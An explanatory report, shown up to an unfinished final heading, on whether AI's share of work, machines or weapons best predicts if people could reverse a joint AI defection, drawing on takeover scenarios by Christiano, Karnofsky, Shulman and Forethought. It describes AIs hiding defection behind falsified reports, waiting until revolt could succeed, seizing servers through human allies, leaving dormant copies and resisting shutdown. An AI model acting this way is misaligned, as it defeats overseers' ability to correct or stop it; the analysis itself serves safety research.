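# Which measure of AI control decides whether people could reverse a joint AI defection: share of work, machines or force

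## The three measures and what reversal requires

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily bring them back under it. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that most work on the subject concerns prevention. Far fewer people have asked whether a loss of control could be reversed. The answer may depend on how much of a country AI was running beforehand, which can be measured in more than one way.

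In a hypothetical country of twenty million people, AI does most of the office work, including insurance claims, payroll, hospital appointments, tax letters and nearly all the programming. It also runs some of the machines, including the cranes and driverless lorries at two ports and the switching on part of the electricity grid. The army has put it in charge of forty patrol drones and one air-defence battery. Then all of these systems stop obeying at once. Could people regain control of the country? If an official could have had only one figure the day before to predict the answer, should it have been AI's share of the work, of the machines or of the weapons?

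In a joint defection, many AI systems stop following human instructions at about the same time and pursue their own ends. Reversal means that people regain control, which requires both stopping the systems and carrying on without them. A hospital that shuts off a rogue records system, for example, has met only the first requirement if its staff can't then find out which drugs each patient takes.

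### What there is to count

Work share is the fraction of labour that AI performs, or of economic output that it produces. If AI clears 70 of every 100 invoices in an accounts office, its work share there is 70%.

That percentage is not straightforward, because a sector's output can depend almost entirely on machines and also on people. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI on the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers how far output would fall without the machines and, separately, without the people. On farms, losing the tractors, weeders and tillers would probably cut yields by well over 90%. Losing the people would cut them by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than 190%, so they can't be shares of a single total. Cotra uses this comparison to define three milestones. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all in it without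 people, parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

To reverse a defection, people would have to bear the loss from removing the AI. The loss from removing the people instead indicates whether the defecting systems could manage alone. Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for the far end of that scale, where AI and machines could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. A country could pass parity in every office while its AI was still unable to replace a burnt-out electrical transformer.

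Physical control is command of machines that act on the world, such as robots, vehicles, power plants and factory equipment. AI has physical control when it steers a lorry, but not when it plans the route for a human driver, who can still go another way. This is true even if AI does that planning work for every lorry in the country.

Coercive capacity is command of weapons, police and military systems, and anything else that can compel people or stop them from acting. The patrol drones are an obvious example, but electronic door locks also count, since whoever commands the locks at a data centre can keep the engineers outside. The categories overlap, because a lock is also a machine, and a power station belongs in both once somebody can threaten to switch it off.

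### Four steps

This report divides reversal into four steps: noticing the defection, stopping the systems, overcoming any resistance they put up, and living without the work they did. The division is the report's own and serves to sort the arguments. Gruetzemacher finds a similar sequence in earlier proposals for handling such incidents: detection, verification, response and recovery, with response covering both containment and what he calls threat neutralization. Resistance has its own step here because the four steps sort the ways people could fail, whereas his sequence orders the responders' tasks.

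In the Tuesday case, people notice the defection within minutes. AIs that could choose whether to be noticed might hide it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs that seem to earn money for the company whose servers they run on while they use those servers for themselves. Work share matters most for noticing, because where AI both writes the reports and reads the logs, few people can see that the reports are false.

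Stopping the systems depends mainly on physical control. Gruetzemacher lists five things that advanced AI needs to keep running: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He thinks a system operating at global scale needs all five, so people could stop it by cutting off any one. People who staff a substation can open a breaker by hand, no matter how much other work AI does, but if AI runs the substation, they have to get in first. Karnofsky grants that an off switch would make things harder for the AIs but doubts that it would be enough, because human allies could use their own names to rent servers and buy property for them. The systems also have to stay stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that they might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, in which case a government that restored the network too early would have to stop them again.

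Coercive capacity matters when the AIs resist, and they can resist effectively without being able to win a war. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs hold a defended site and have enough destructive power to make an attacker hesitate, as many small countries do today. Threats against a political leader or chief executive would also work, so counting weapons can understate the AIs' ability to resist.

Whether people can live without the work AI does depends partly on its share of that work, but a raw percentage is a poor measure because some tasks, such as supplying insulin, can't wait a month the way invoices can. Physical control matters too, since the ports in the example have stopped along with the offices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, enough disruption can cost people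 their control even if no AI acquires any. For example, if a payroll system stops running, wages don't arrive, even though the system has gained no power over anyone.

The steps also affect one another, because the longer people take to put down a defection, the longer they have to manage without AI. That could mean three days if they win quickly, or a whole winter if they have to besiege the data centres until spring. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, touched on both problems in an interview with Filan (2021). He said people would find it hard to take work back from AI because they would have nothing comparably efficient to turn to and because the systems could stop them.

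People have to complete all four steps, so the deciding measure is the one whose step fails first as AI takes on more. That may differ between countries. A country with hand-operated substations and an automated army would fail at overcoming resistance. A country with human soldiers but no remaining clerks would probably win the confrontation and then struggle to feed its population.

### Unable or unwilling

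Chin and colleagues describe a working control loop as sensing, decision-making and intervention. In the breakdown above, noticing is a kind of sensing and stopping the systems is intervention, but no step covers the decision to act. That decision needs separate treatment because people can fail at it even when everything else works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on the distinction between these two cases. Governments need response plans for cases where recovery is extremely costly, but where it is impossible they can only prepare in advance, by changing the physical conditions so that recovery becomes possible, though still costly. In his most serious class of emergency, the authorities shut down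 power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to avert something worse. Losing power could affect life-support equipment that a great many people depend on, so a government able to order the shutdown might choose not to. Gruetzemacher proposes making the shutdown survivable beforehand, with secure supplies of food and medicine and backup power, reasoning that officials are more likely to authorise a measure if they know they can manage the harm it causes.

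Other definitions of loss of control set a different threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared several and found that they differ on whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that wording, a coding system that wiped a company's live database against explicit instructions might qualify, even though people easily regained control of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term only for cases where people have no clear way to regain control.

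Stix and colleagues separate "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though possibly with great losses, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and which they equate with human extinction. They also plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe but easy to stop, or one that does little damage but is permanent. Anyone studying reversal needs to tell these cases apart.

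When AIs do a large share of the work, people tend to be unwilling to shut them down, even though they can, because they dread the disruption that would follow. When AIs have coercive capacity, people may be unable to shut them down at all. The border between the two is soft, since no government could accept a shutdown that would starve the country before the next harvest. The difference still matters in practice, because unwilling people can change their minds overnight if the alternative gets bad enough, whereas people who are unable to act must first acquire some new means. Which obstacle applies also depends on who wants the shutdown. One government may want to cut the power to servers on a neighbour's territory, and Gruetzemacher notes that it must then either win the neighbour's agreement or violate its sovereignty.

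### Delegated and seized control, totals and single sites

The ports and drones in the example are under delegated control, which people gave to AI on purpose. Suppose that on Wednesday the systems also break into a water company's network and take over its pumps. That is seized control, which AI takes without authorization, by hacking or by persuading someone. Both kinds occur in Karnofsky's scenario, where people hand over robots and weapons because they benefit from doing so, and the AIs covertly obtain more servers and property. Deployment figures cover only delegated control, so the total under AI control could be higher than the figure the official read on Monday.

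The Singapore Consensus draws a related distinction between people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The two distinctions are different, because an AI can actively undermine human control after people have delegated control to it. For example, a defence ministry may deliberately hand over its drones to an AI that then refuses to give them back.

A world total can also mislead. If AI ran 3% of the world's power stations, it would matter greatly whether those included the ones supplying the largest data centres. Supplying those centres is a chokepoint, a small activity on which much other activity depends. Karnofsky writes that what counts is the total number and resources of AIs against those of humans, yet his AIs begin with a modest amount of property that is safe from shutdown. These positions are consistent if the protected property decides whether people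 can stop the systems early on and the totals decide a long conflict afterwards. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that some of his five dependencies would be enough for an AI to survive locally or regionally. Chin and colleagues add that people who lose control at a lower level may keep it at a higher one, so a city could lose its port permanently while the country around it recovered.

### Why the threshold might be sharp or blurred

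There might be a definite percentage at which reversal fails if the systems gain by waiting, but none of this shows that there is one. Suppose that an AI values the outcome of continued obedience at 30, a successful defection at 100 and a failed one at zero. It does best to obey while the chance of success is under 30% and to defect once the chance is higher. That chance may rise by only a point a month as people hand over more, but the AI's behaviour changes all at once. Karnofsky compares the situation to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see an opening to act together. Christiano's *What failure looks like* also describes AI systems changing their behaviour once people could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure. If this is right, years of good behaviour below the threshold reveal little about where it is.

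A mathematical model from the research group EleutherAI has a similar tipping point. On its central path, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small disturbances then tip the system into a full takeover. That figure is a fraction of the work that AI does, which is different from work share. EleutherAI's longer account, *dynamical models of ai governability*, sets its "high risk" line at 10% and acknowledges that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The model gives more reason to expect a threshold than to trust any particular number for it.

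People might also lose control gradually, with no single day marking the loss. Christiano described to Filan a rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens, with nobody to hold to account. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover* argues that the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change the outcome, may come well before AI holds visible political power or a monopoly on violence. That would put it before the day of any defection. In one of the essay's examples, a dangerous system is still safely confined, but other developers are about to build their own and nobody has time to talk them out of it. None of the three measures would look alarming at that point.

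### The assumption that the systems act together

The question is what would follow if AI systems defected jointly, which is separate from how likely they are to do so. On likelihood, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, and declined to give a probability. The studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025.

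Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate and sets aside why they would. Many people expect rivalry between AI companies and between governments to keep any one AI in check, but Karnofsky replies that this rivalry helps little if the AIs side with one another against humans. The answer depends a good deal on the assumption that they do. If half the systems in the example kept obeying, they could help to trace the rest, guard the substations and take over the most urgent hospital work. People could then recover from a level of AI control that would have defeated them had every system defected.

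## Arguments that dependence on AI work sets the threshold

A society that can't get by without AI can't safely shut it down, however many soldiers it has. This is the main reason to think that AI's share of work decides whether people could reverse a joint defection. Christiano made this argument in *What failure looks like* (March 2019).

### How a failure becomes unrecoverable

In Christiano's scenario, companies and governments train AI to improve whatever they can easily measure, well before any defection. A police force can lower its crime figures by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and rewarding an AI system for lower figures does not favor the honest method. People correct the worst distortions until this becomes too complicated and they leave it to AI as well. By then, AI systems have learned to improve the same figures that people would need to detect a defection.

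The danger in the second half of the essay comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training tries many variations of a system's behaviour and keeps those that score well. Some variations may seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well too, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them, but he worries because many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence. But training changes systems a little at a time, so the tendency might appear while a system was still too clumsy to benefit from it.

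People would find such systems hard to root out. Promoting systems that seem well behaved rewards the appearance of good behavior, whether or not it is real. Inspectors also have to understand more than the systems they inspect, so once AI can outthink people, the inspectors must be AI too, and training could give them the same tendency.

In Christiano's scenario, AI systems spend years earning money for their owners and giving policy advice good enough that more people ask for it. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company steals money, or a law-enforcement system seizes resources to stop officials from shutting it down. Officials deal with each case separately. He thinks that if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a large one.

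While AI systems behave well, society grows more dependent on them, until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. The systems then stop behaving well, because a catastrophe would now leave them with more influence than good behaviour could.

Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. In his scenario, a few systems fail under the strain, others meet conditions that their training didn't cover, and frightened people make matters worse. Suppose the country of twenty million needs 60% of its usual food, power and medicine to survive a month, and losing AI would cut supplies by 30 percentage points. It would survive on the remaining 70%. But if a flood had already cut supplies by 15 points, the same defection would leave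 only 55%, which is too little. AI does the same share of the work in both cases, so any safe limit on that share would need a margin for emergencies such as floods.

### Where the argument needs something besides dependence

Dependence explains why people can't switch everything off and start again. Christiano finds it hard to see how they could withstand such a failure without a large effort to rely less on fragile machines, which might itself be very expensive. But in his catastrophe, influence-seeking systems also remain that people probably can't get rid of, and dependence doesn't explain why they can't. A country could get through a winter without AI and still find those systems in control of its power stations. Christiano says little about how the systems would resist removal, or whether failures in offices would be enough without failures in the grid or the army.

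A quieter version of the story does involve force. Military leaders give an order that is ignored, and their emergency response then fails for the same reason. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that readers would overlook the robot armies this implies. The leaders would have the same problem in a country where AI ran only the army, so this version is weak evidence for work share as a general measure.

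During Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (February 2023), an audience member pointed out that a large fraction of humanity would already die if the power grid went down. Christiano found this plausible and said one could imagine the same of cars. Yet he thought people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them at once. His judgment is little guide to the systems of 2026. But people at the time depended far more on the grid than on deep learning, and nobody thinks the grid might take over, because engineers can repair it without resistance. Dependence can make a failure very harmful, but people could still reverse it unless something else prevented them.

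The talk also changes what AI would be doing by then. Christiano imagines AI running warehouses, factories and data centres, writing most code, handling complicated lawsuits and making most trades. It would also do most of the monitoring of other AI, enforce ordinary laws and fight any war, partly because people couldn't make the decisions quickly enough. Some of this work, such as flying drones or guarding substations, also gives AI physical control or coercive capacity. Because AI has a high work share, extensive physical control and great coercive capacity together, the scenario can't show which of them matters. If AI did not do the policing and fighting, it would be much less obvious that it would win.

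Christiano expects AI systems to become able to take over if they acted together, even in the futures he hopes for. In those futures, people cross that threshold only once they have good reason to believe that the systems wouldn't try, and from then on they rely on the systems' motives.

### Why the systems might all move at once

Even if people couldn't reverse a joint AI defection, that wouldn't make one likely. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but leaders have little reason to do so and no good way to arrange it. An influential AI system also has a lot to lose in a catastrophe, and might prefer to stop other systems from defecting.

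Christiano answers in the talk, using a comparison close to Karnofsky's civil war, that each system benefits from defecting only if the others defect too. Either every system obeys because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or every system defects because it expects the others to join in, and both situations are stable. A war could move the systems from obedience to defection by making it harder for people to spot problems and intervene. A few early defections could do the same if they made the world strange enough for other systems to conclude that people were losing control.

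On this account, dependence on AI affects how many systems must defect to start a wider revolt. If people could easily manage without AI, a dozen defecting systems would fail and the others would go on obeying, but if people couldn't, the same dozen might lead all the others to join. The critical share of work would then depend partly on what the systems expected one another to do, which economic statistics don't measure.

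Small failures could warn people, but Christiano thinks developers might respond to them in a way that backfires. If a system wrecks the server it runs on, its developers will be tempted to train it not to do that. The system may then learn to behave well, or only to avoid misbehaviour that people can still correct. He called the talk's conclusions somewhat speculative and put the probability of outcomes like these in the tens of percent, rather than calling them very likely.

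### Losing leverage while the systems still obey

As AI does a growing share of the work, people might lose power even if no system ever defects. Kulveit and colleagues introduced this idea as gradual disempowerment in 2025, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that they contrasted it with the sudden loss of control in older accounts. They start by observing that governments and firms look after people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers, and a firm needs staff. If either treats people badly enough, they strike, stop paying taxes or refuse to fight. Once AI does the work, AI owners pay most of the tax and machines do the fighting, people could still do all of these things, but few officials would have to care.

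The effect also extends to customs and beliefs. A way of life that left its followers unable to work used to die out because they couldn't support themselves. With AI doing the work, it could survive and spread.

Dependence on AI work hinders reversal by taking away people's power to make their government decide on it. Suppose the public in the example country wants the government to take AI out of the benefits office, and the government doesn't want to. Twenty years earlier, the clerks could have gone on strike until the government gave in, but now there are no clerks. The system has always followed the ministry's instructions and would shut down if the minister told it to, but the public has lost its means of making the minister do so.

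*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people who stop earning wages still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from newly built systems may push their pay down to the cost of keeping them running, and a government could tax anything above that at more than 50%. Whoever has the money also decides which films, news and ideas find buyers, even if AI makes all of them. The reply accepts that most people could lose their influence, and expects power to collect in the hands of a few owners, executives and officials. It argues that those few need not lose power too, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. It estimates that a scenario in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of making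 AI do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, from what the writer describes as rough notes after a couple of days' reading.

A defender of the 2025 paper answered in the comments that ownership matters only as far as the state is willing to enforce it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings hardly lost their powers through gradual, peaceful change. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to those two. If this is the better reading of the history, force or the prospect of it moved power from one group to another, and dependence on the king's services had little to do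 with it.

The reply is persuasive about a world of obedient AI, but it explicitly excludes sabotage by misaligned systems. After a joint defection, investors would own shares in companies whose machines no longer followed orders, and a tax on AI earnings would raise nothing. The reply is relevant to reversal mainly before a defection. If a few dozen people kept real control of the systems, they could order a shutdown without persuading anybody else, but their income would depend on not doing so.

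### Economic growth as a warning sign

If dependence on AI matters most, people might look to economic statistics for a warning. Many forecasters have used growth in this way. Cotra once defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Christiano defines a slow AI takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

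Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could easily come before GDP growth sped up at all. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might result from different advances and follow them after different delays. Anyone who uses growth to judge how near the point of no return is has to show that the advances and the delays roughly match.

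He gives several reasons why they might not. Success in politics or war may take a narrower set of skills than running a whole economy, and AI may acquire those skills sooner. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace clerks, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Conquest can be faster than economic transformation. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, whereas firms transforming an economy have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add nothing to growth.

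Kokotajlo thinks an AI system might not need to take power, because it could be enough to neutralize the people who would stop it. In 2020, those people were a small group of researchers writing blog posts. If a faulty safety method had produced the system, the system would only have to help persuade officials that the method had worked. Many respected people would probably already be telling officials the same thing.

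Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was apparently still on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not speed up much until around 1850. He thinks that nobody in the year 1000 could have said which culture would dominate the world, but that by 1700 the outcome was fairly clear and hard to change.

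A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Judging by population, the commenter thought Britain's growth of 0.14% a year was very fast by earlier standards. A population growing at that rate doubles every 500 years, so the world's would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while standard estimates put the increase at around fifty-fold. Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because growth began to look unusual then, and that the point of no return had already passed by that date. But he agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better gauge than world output, and came to think the precedent supported him less than he had believed.

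Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, supported the case with economists' finding that major technologies such as the steam engine and the computer tend to arrive well before the productivity gains they bring. Output may even fall at first while firms pay to reorganize. Christiano remained unconvinced when Kokotajlo discussed the essay with him. He expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so AI could speed up growth in the months or years before much better systems arrived. Kokotajlo says that his arguments aren't conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His arguments are enough to make growth an unreliable warning sign, though they don't establish whether the point of no return would come before or after growth accelerates.

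He was criticizing growth as a signal of timing, but AI's share of output is a different measure. If 80% of a country's payroll and insurance work moved from clerks to AI and output stayed the same, GDP would hardly change, but dependence would rise sharply. The economy could also boom with little increase in dependence if AI designed a few excellent drugs that people continued to make and distribute.

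Some of his scenarios are still evidence against using work share as the measure. The adviser that costs a million dollars a day does almost none of the country's work. If it gained control of the government, people could easily live without it but would have difficulty removing it. Europeans likewise coerced coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia in 1700 without doing most of the work there. They had ships, forts and harbours, which are a small part of any economy but account for many of the places where trade can be stopped.

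### Whose work, in which sectors, and how replaceable

Anyone who proposed a work-share threshold would first have to decide which AI systems' work to count. When the audience asked about the power grid, Christiano said that his argument concerned a particular class of AI systems, produced in a certain way, and not every electronic device. If AI does 60% of a country's work but only a third of that comes from systems that would defect together, the defection removes 20% of the country's work and AI still does the other 40%. If nearly all the systems are copies of one model, the same 60% could disappear in an afternoon. The count would also have to include AI that people don't usually think of as a worker, such as software that checks other AI for faults.

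The sectors in which AI works matter at least as much as its overall share of work. Two countries could each have a work share of 50%, one because AI does all of its office work and the other because AI does half of everything, including water treatment and food distribution. If that work stopped, the first could delay its invoices, but the second might run out of clean water within days. Neither hours worked nor market value would reveal the difference, since water is cheap and a treatment plant needs few staff. Policing and military work need to be counted separately, because losing them affects whether people can stop the systems as well as how they live afterwards.

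How easily people could replace the AI depends on the skilled workers and supplies they still have. A hospital that automated its pharmacy last year can probably rehire its former pharmacists. After twenty years, some of them will have died, the rest will never have used the current equipment, and nobody will have trained their successors. Supplies matter because they give people time to adapt. A city can retrain its lorry drivers if it has three months of grain, but not if it has only three days' worth. People might also replace the AI with simpler machines, or with AI from a developer whose systems hadn't defected, if they could tell which systems those were.

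A threshold that took all this into account might limit systems from any one developer to a tenth of the work in water, power, food and medicine, unless people could take that work over within a week. This would be very different from a threshold of "60% of the economy". The tenth and the week are placeholders, and the real numbers can't be worked out from Christiano's argument or Kulveit's.

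## Arguments that control of force sets the threshold

AI could do nearly all of a country's work and still lose a confrontation if nothing could stop soldiers from walking into the data centres. But people can't get rid of systems that are able to kill or disarm anyone who tries. On this view, an official who could have only one figure should ask for the share of the country's force that AI commands.

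### Shulman and Christiano on robot armies

In 2019 Carl Shulman, who researches risks from advanced AI, complained that robot armies were being overlooked. He was objecting to a Vox article that had misread part of Christiano's essay as a story about human irrelevance, in which society breaks down and persuasive machines go on giving advice that some people follow. In Shulman's version, AI systems with the wrong goals end up controlling or building the military power that matters, and they use it to dispossess humanity. By then people couldn't fight back even if they were united.

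Christiano agreed with most of this. He said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, and that the article had misread him as meaning influence over people's opinions. But he didn't think AI would have to be able to beat a united humanity, and he expected failure to come sooner because there are easier ways to lose than a clean war. He also worried that both accounts would mislead people. Those who hear that AI will exploit their divisions may think unity is a solution, when it only buys time. Talk of robot armies may lead people to think they are safe as long as no such army exists, but he thought they would be in trouble anyway.

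Shulman accepted that AI could use other tools, and that it could act earlier against a divided world. But he replied that either way the story ends with AI "controlling the means of coercive force", and that readers should know this. Christiano agreed about the end state but wanted people to focus on the last moments when they could still have changed course. He wrote that it is far too late once robot armies are killing everyone, and guessed that the armies might come about a year after things went badly wrong.

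Suppose that in March an AI adviser persuades the cabinet to order ten thousand military robots. The robots arrive in September and stop obeying in December. Christiano would look for the decisive event in March or earlier, while Shulman's end state arrives in December. But until September people command every weapon in the country and could still cancel the order. March is decisive only if something keeps them from cancelling, such as trust in the adviser or fear of a neighbour that is also buying robots. People who still control the means of force can undo many earlier mistakes if they notice them and are willing to act. This is the best reason to use control of force to judge whether people could reverse a defection. But because reversal depends on those two conditions, AI's share of force could look reassuringly low for months after people had, in practice, lost the ability to use their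 weapons.

Another commenter questioned whether AI would need an army, since it might take over mainly through persuasion, with humans doing most of the violence to each other. A count of automated weapons would then stay at zero throughout the takeover. To include this case, a measure of coercive capacity has to cover whose orders human soldiers follow as well as whether AI operates the weapons.

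Shulman also described a possible mixed outcome in which the United States and China lose control of their AI systems, including their robot armies, while Japan keeps control of its own, leaving a patchwork of human-run and autonomous states. AI could do the same share of the work in all three countries, so that share wouldn't explain why Japan survived. But Japan's AI assistants also stay obedient in this example, so it can't show that control of the army alone made the difference. Shulman thought most intermediate outcomes were unstable because people would either reverse the damage while they still could or go on to lose nearly everything.

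### From copies to weapons

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes one way AI systems that start with no weapons could acquire them, even if they aren't much cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working from home on a computer can do, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

He roughly estimates that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a combined 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. This many copies would be more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more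 copies on each one.

These copies have no bodies, and most of them run in a few places that people could attack or switch off once the threat was obvious. Karnofsky therefore imagines the AIs acquiring equipment from a defended headquarters. They might build weapons in their own factories, develop a weapon powerful enough to make numbers unimportant, or break into the computers that run everyone else's equipment. They might also get unsuspecting people to manufacture robots that the AIs could later take over. People could switch off any AI they caught helping the headquarters, but they would then struggle to use their own servers and robots.

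Karnofsky's measure, the total number and resources on each side, would matter in a long war. But on the first day, 300 million AI copies in buildings that people can enter are worth less in a fight than a few thousand in a building that people can't. Resources also have to be usable. If a country owns 500 tanks but AIs have disabled the software that aims them, the tanks shouldn't be counted on the human side.

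The headcount is also too uncertain to serve as a threshold, because it changes so much with the assumptions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates that an AI company could run between one and ten billion human-equivalent copies by 2030, if AI by then used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. That is roughly 3 to 30 times Karnofsky's number.

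A second scenario in Karnofsky's essay is a more direct argument against relying on totals. In it, cautious people allow human-level AI only a tiny portion of the world's computers. One AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruits human allies who rent more servers for it. To outsiders, the operation looks like a small firm trading on the financial markets. Karnofsky describes this world with Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The day before the break-in, AI's share of the work, the machines and the weapons is close to zero. Whether people can reverse the defection depends on how soon they notice it and how much spare computing power is for rent, and none of the three measures covers either.

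A reader of the essay objected that this assumes remarkably good coordination. To bribe officials, command drones and secure property around the world as parts of one plan, the AIs would need something like a general staff, with a constantly updated picture of the world as good as the American military's. The reader asked which specific abilities this would take, and whether AI systems would set off alarms while acquiring them. Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. They would still need a way to work out which other systems to trust and what to do if half the plan failed.

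The objection is strongest against the final war, because the AIs might lose if many systems stayed on the human side. It is weaker against the headquarters, because a few copies of one model could hide on a company's servers without help from any other developer's AI. But a headquarters on its own is vulnerable, since obedient systems elsewhere could help the authorities cut off its money and supplies.

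### How much of the army is enough

AI might not need more force than people have. Forethought argues that a person or small group using AI to seize a state might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces. Past plotters have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. If the same were true of a joint AI defection, the threshold for coercive capacity could be far below half.

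In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the podcast's host, Filan, objected that somebody with two-thirds of an army ought to beat somebody with one-third. Davidson agreed, as long as the two-thirds all know that they are on the same side. If they don't, a tenth of the army can seize the important buildings, announce that it has won and go unchallenged, because a coup depends largely on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. He suggested that a plotter might succeed in an automated army if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

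A low threshold may not carry over to AI acting for itself. Human soldiers can stand aside in a coup because they expect to keep their jobs and pensions under the new president. An AI that announced it was taking the country for itself would have trouble convincing them of this. If a tenth of the army's machines turned on the population with no human leader, human soldiers in the rest of the army would have strong reasons to resist. This would be more like an invasion than a coup, so the number of weapons on each side would matter again.

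AI systems could avoid this problem by helping a person seize power first. Forethought considers a would-be dictator who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to him. His coup might work for a while, until the systems took power themselves. By then the soldiers would have accepted a human ruler, and the systems would take over a country that had already stopped resisting. An official watching for an AI takeover might not recognize this as one until the systems had taken power.

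Obedient machines could also stay passive because people had told them to. An army worried about human plotters might sensibly order its robots to hold fire whenever it was unclear who was in charge. During a joint defection, that rule would keep the obedient robots out of the fight. Forethought tentatively proposes banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, while still letting them fight foreign invaders and other AI systems on home soil. Without the exception for AI systems, most of a country's machines could be obedient and still not help it.

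Human soldiers might stand aside because they are confused. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters break into it and have it tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. The adviser commands no weapons. In a joint defection, a system like this could mislead the officers without any plotters. The country of twenty million has given AI only forty drones and one air-defence battery, a very small share of its force. But if AI also carried messages between the barracks, brigade commanders might spend the first night unsure whether the capital had fallen. So a measure of coercive capacity has to include the army's communications and its sources of advice, much of which would otherwise count as office work.

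A small share of force might be enough for AIs to seize a country's capital, but holding the country would also depend on their share of work and control of machines. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers still had their guns, but the country wouldn't function well without everybody else's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could remove this check, much as automating the benefits office removed the clerks' power to strike. But if AI can't run the ports without human mechanics, people who lose the initial fight can still refuse to repair the cranes.

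The variety of military systems is a further difficulty for AI. Davidson expects hundreds of AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment and to interact in complicated ways. He told AXRP that it might be really hard for one AI to build all this so that it, or its copies, could later take control. Contractors' staff or weaker AI systems might review the designs and spot flaws that would allow a takeover, and armies already look for foreign spies who want the same kind of access. Davidson was talking about a company's chances of staging a coup, and he said he didn't know how the contest would turn out.

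Forethought gives a reason why the variety might be superficial. If one developer's AI were far better at weapons research than any other, it might design most of the army's systems and, in a hurry, reuse the same software in many of them. A few flaws would then expose most of the force. To use invented figures, an army with 20% of its weapons on one shared system could be in more danger than an army with 60% spread over several unrelated ones. A measure of control over force would therefore have to count shared designs and shared commanders as well as weapons.

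It therefore recommends that armies buy from several independent providers and that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also suggests a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended. Against a joint defection, the off-switch looks the most useful, provided that people can still reach it and the systems haven't disabled it. Buying from several providers protects an army if one developer's systems defect, but much less if every developer's systems defect together. Dividing command among more officers is little use once the machines ignore officers.

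### Force that nobody handed over

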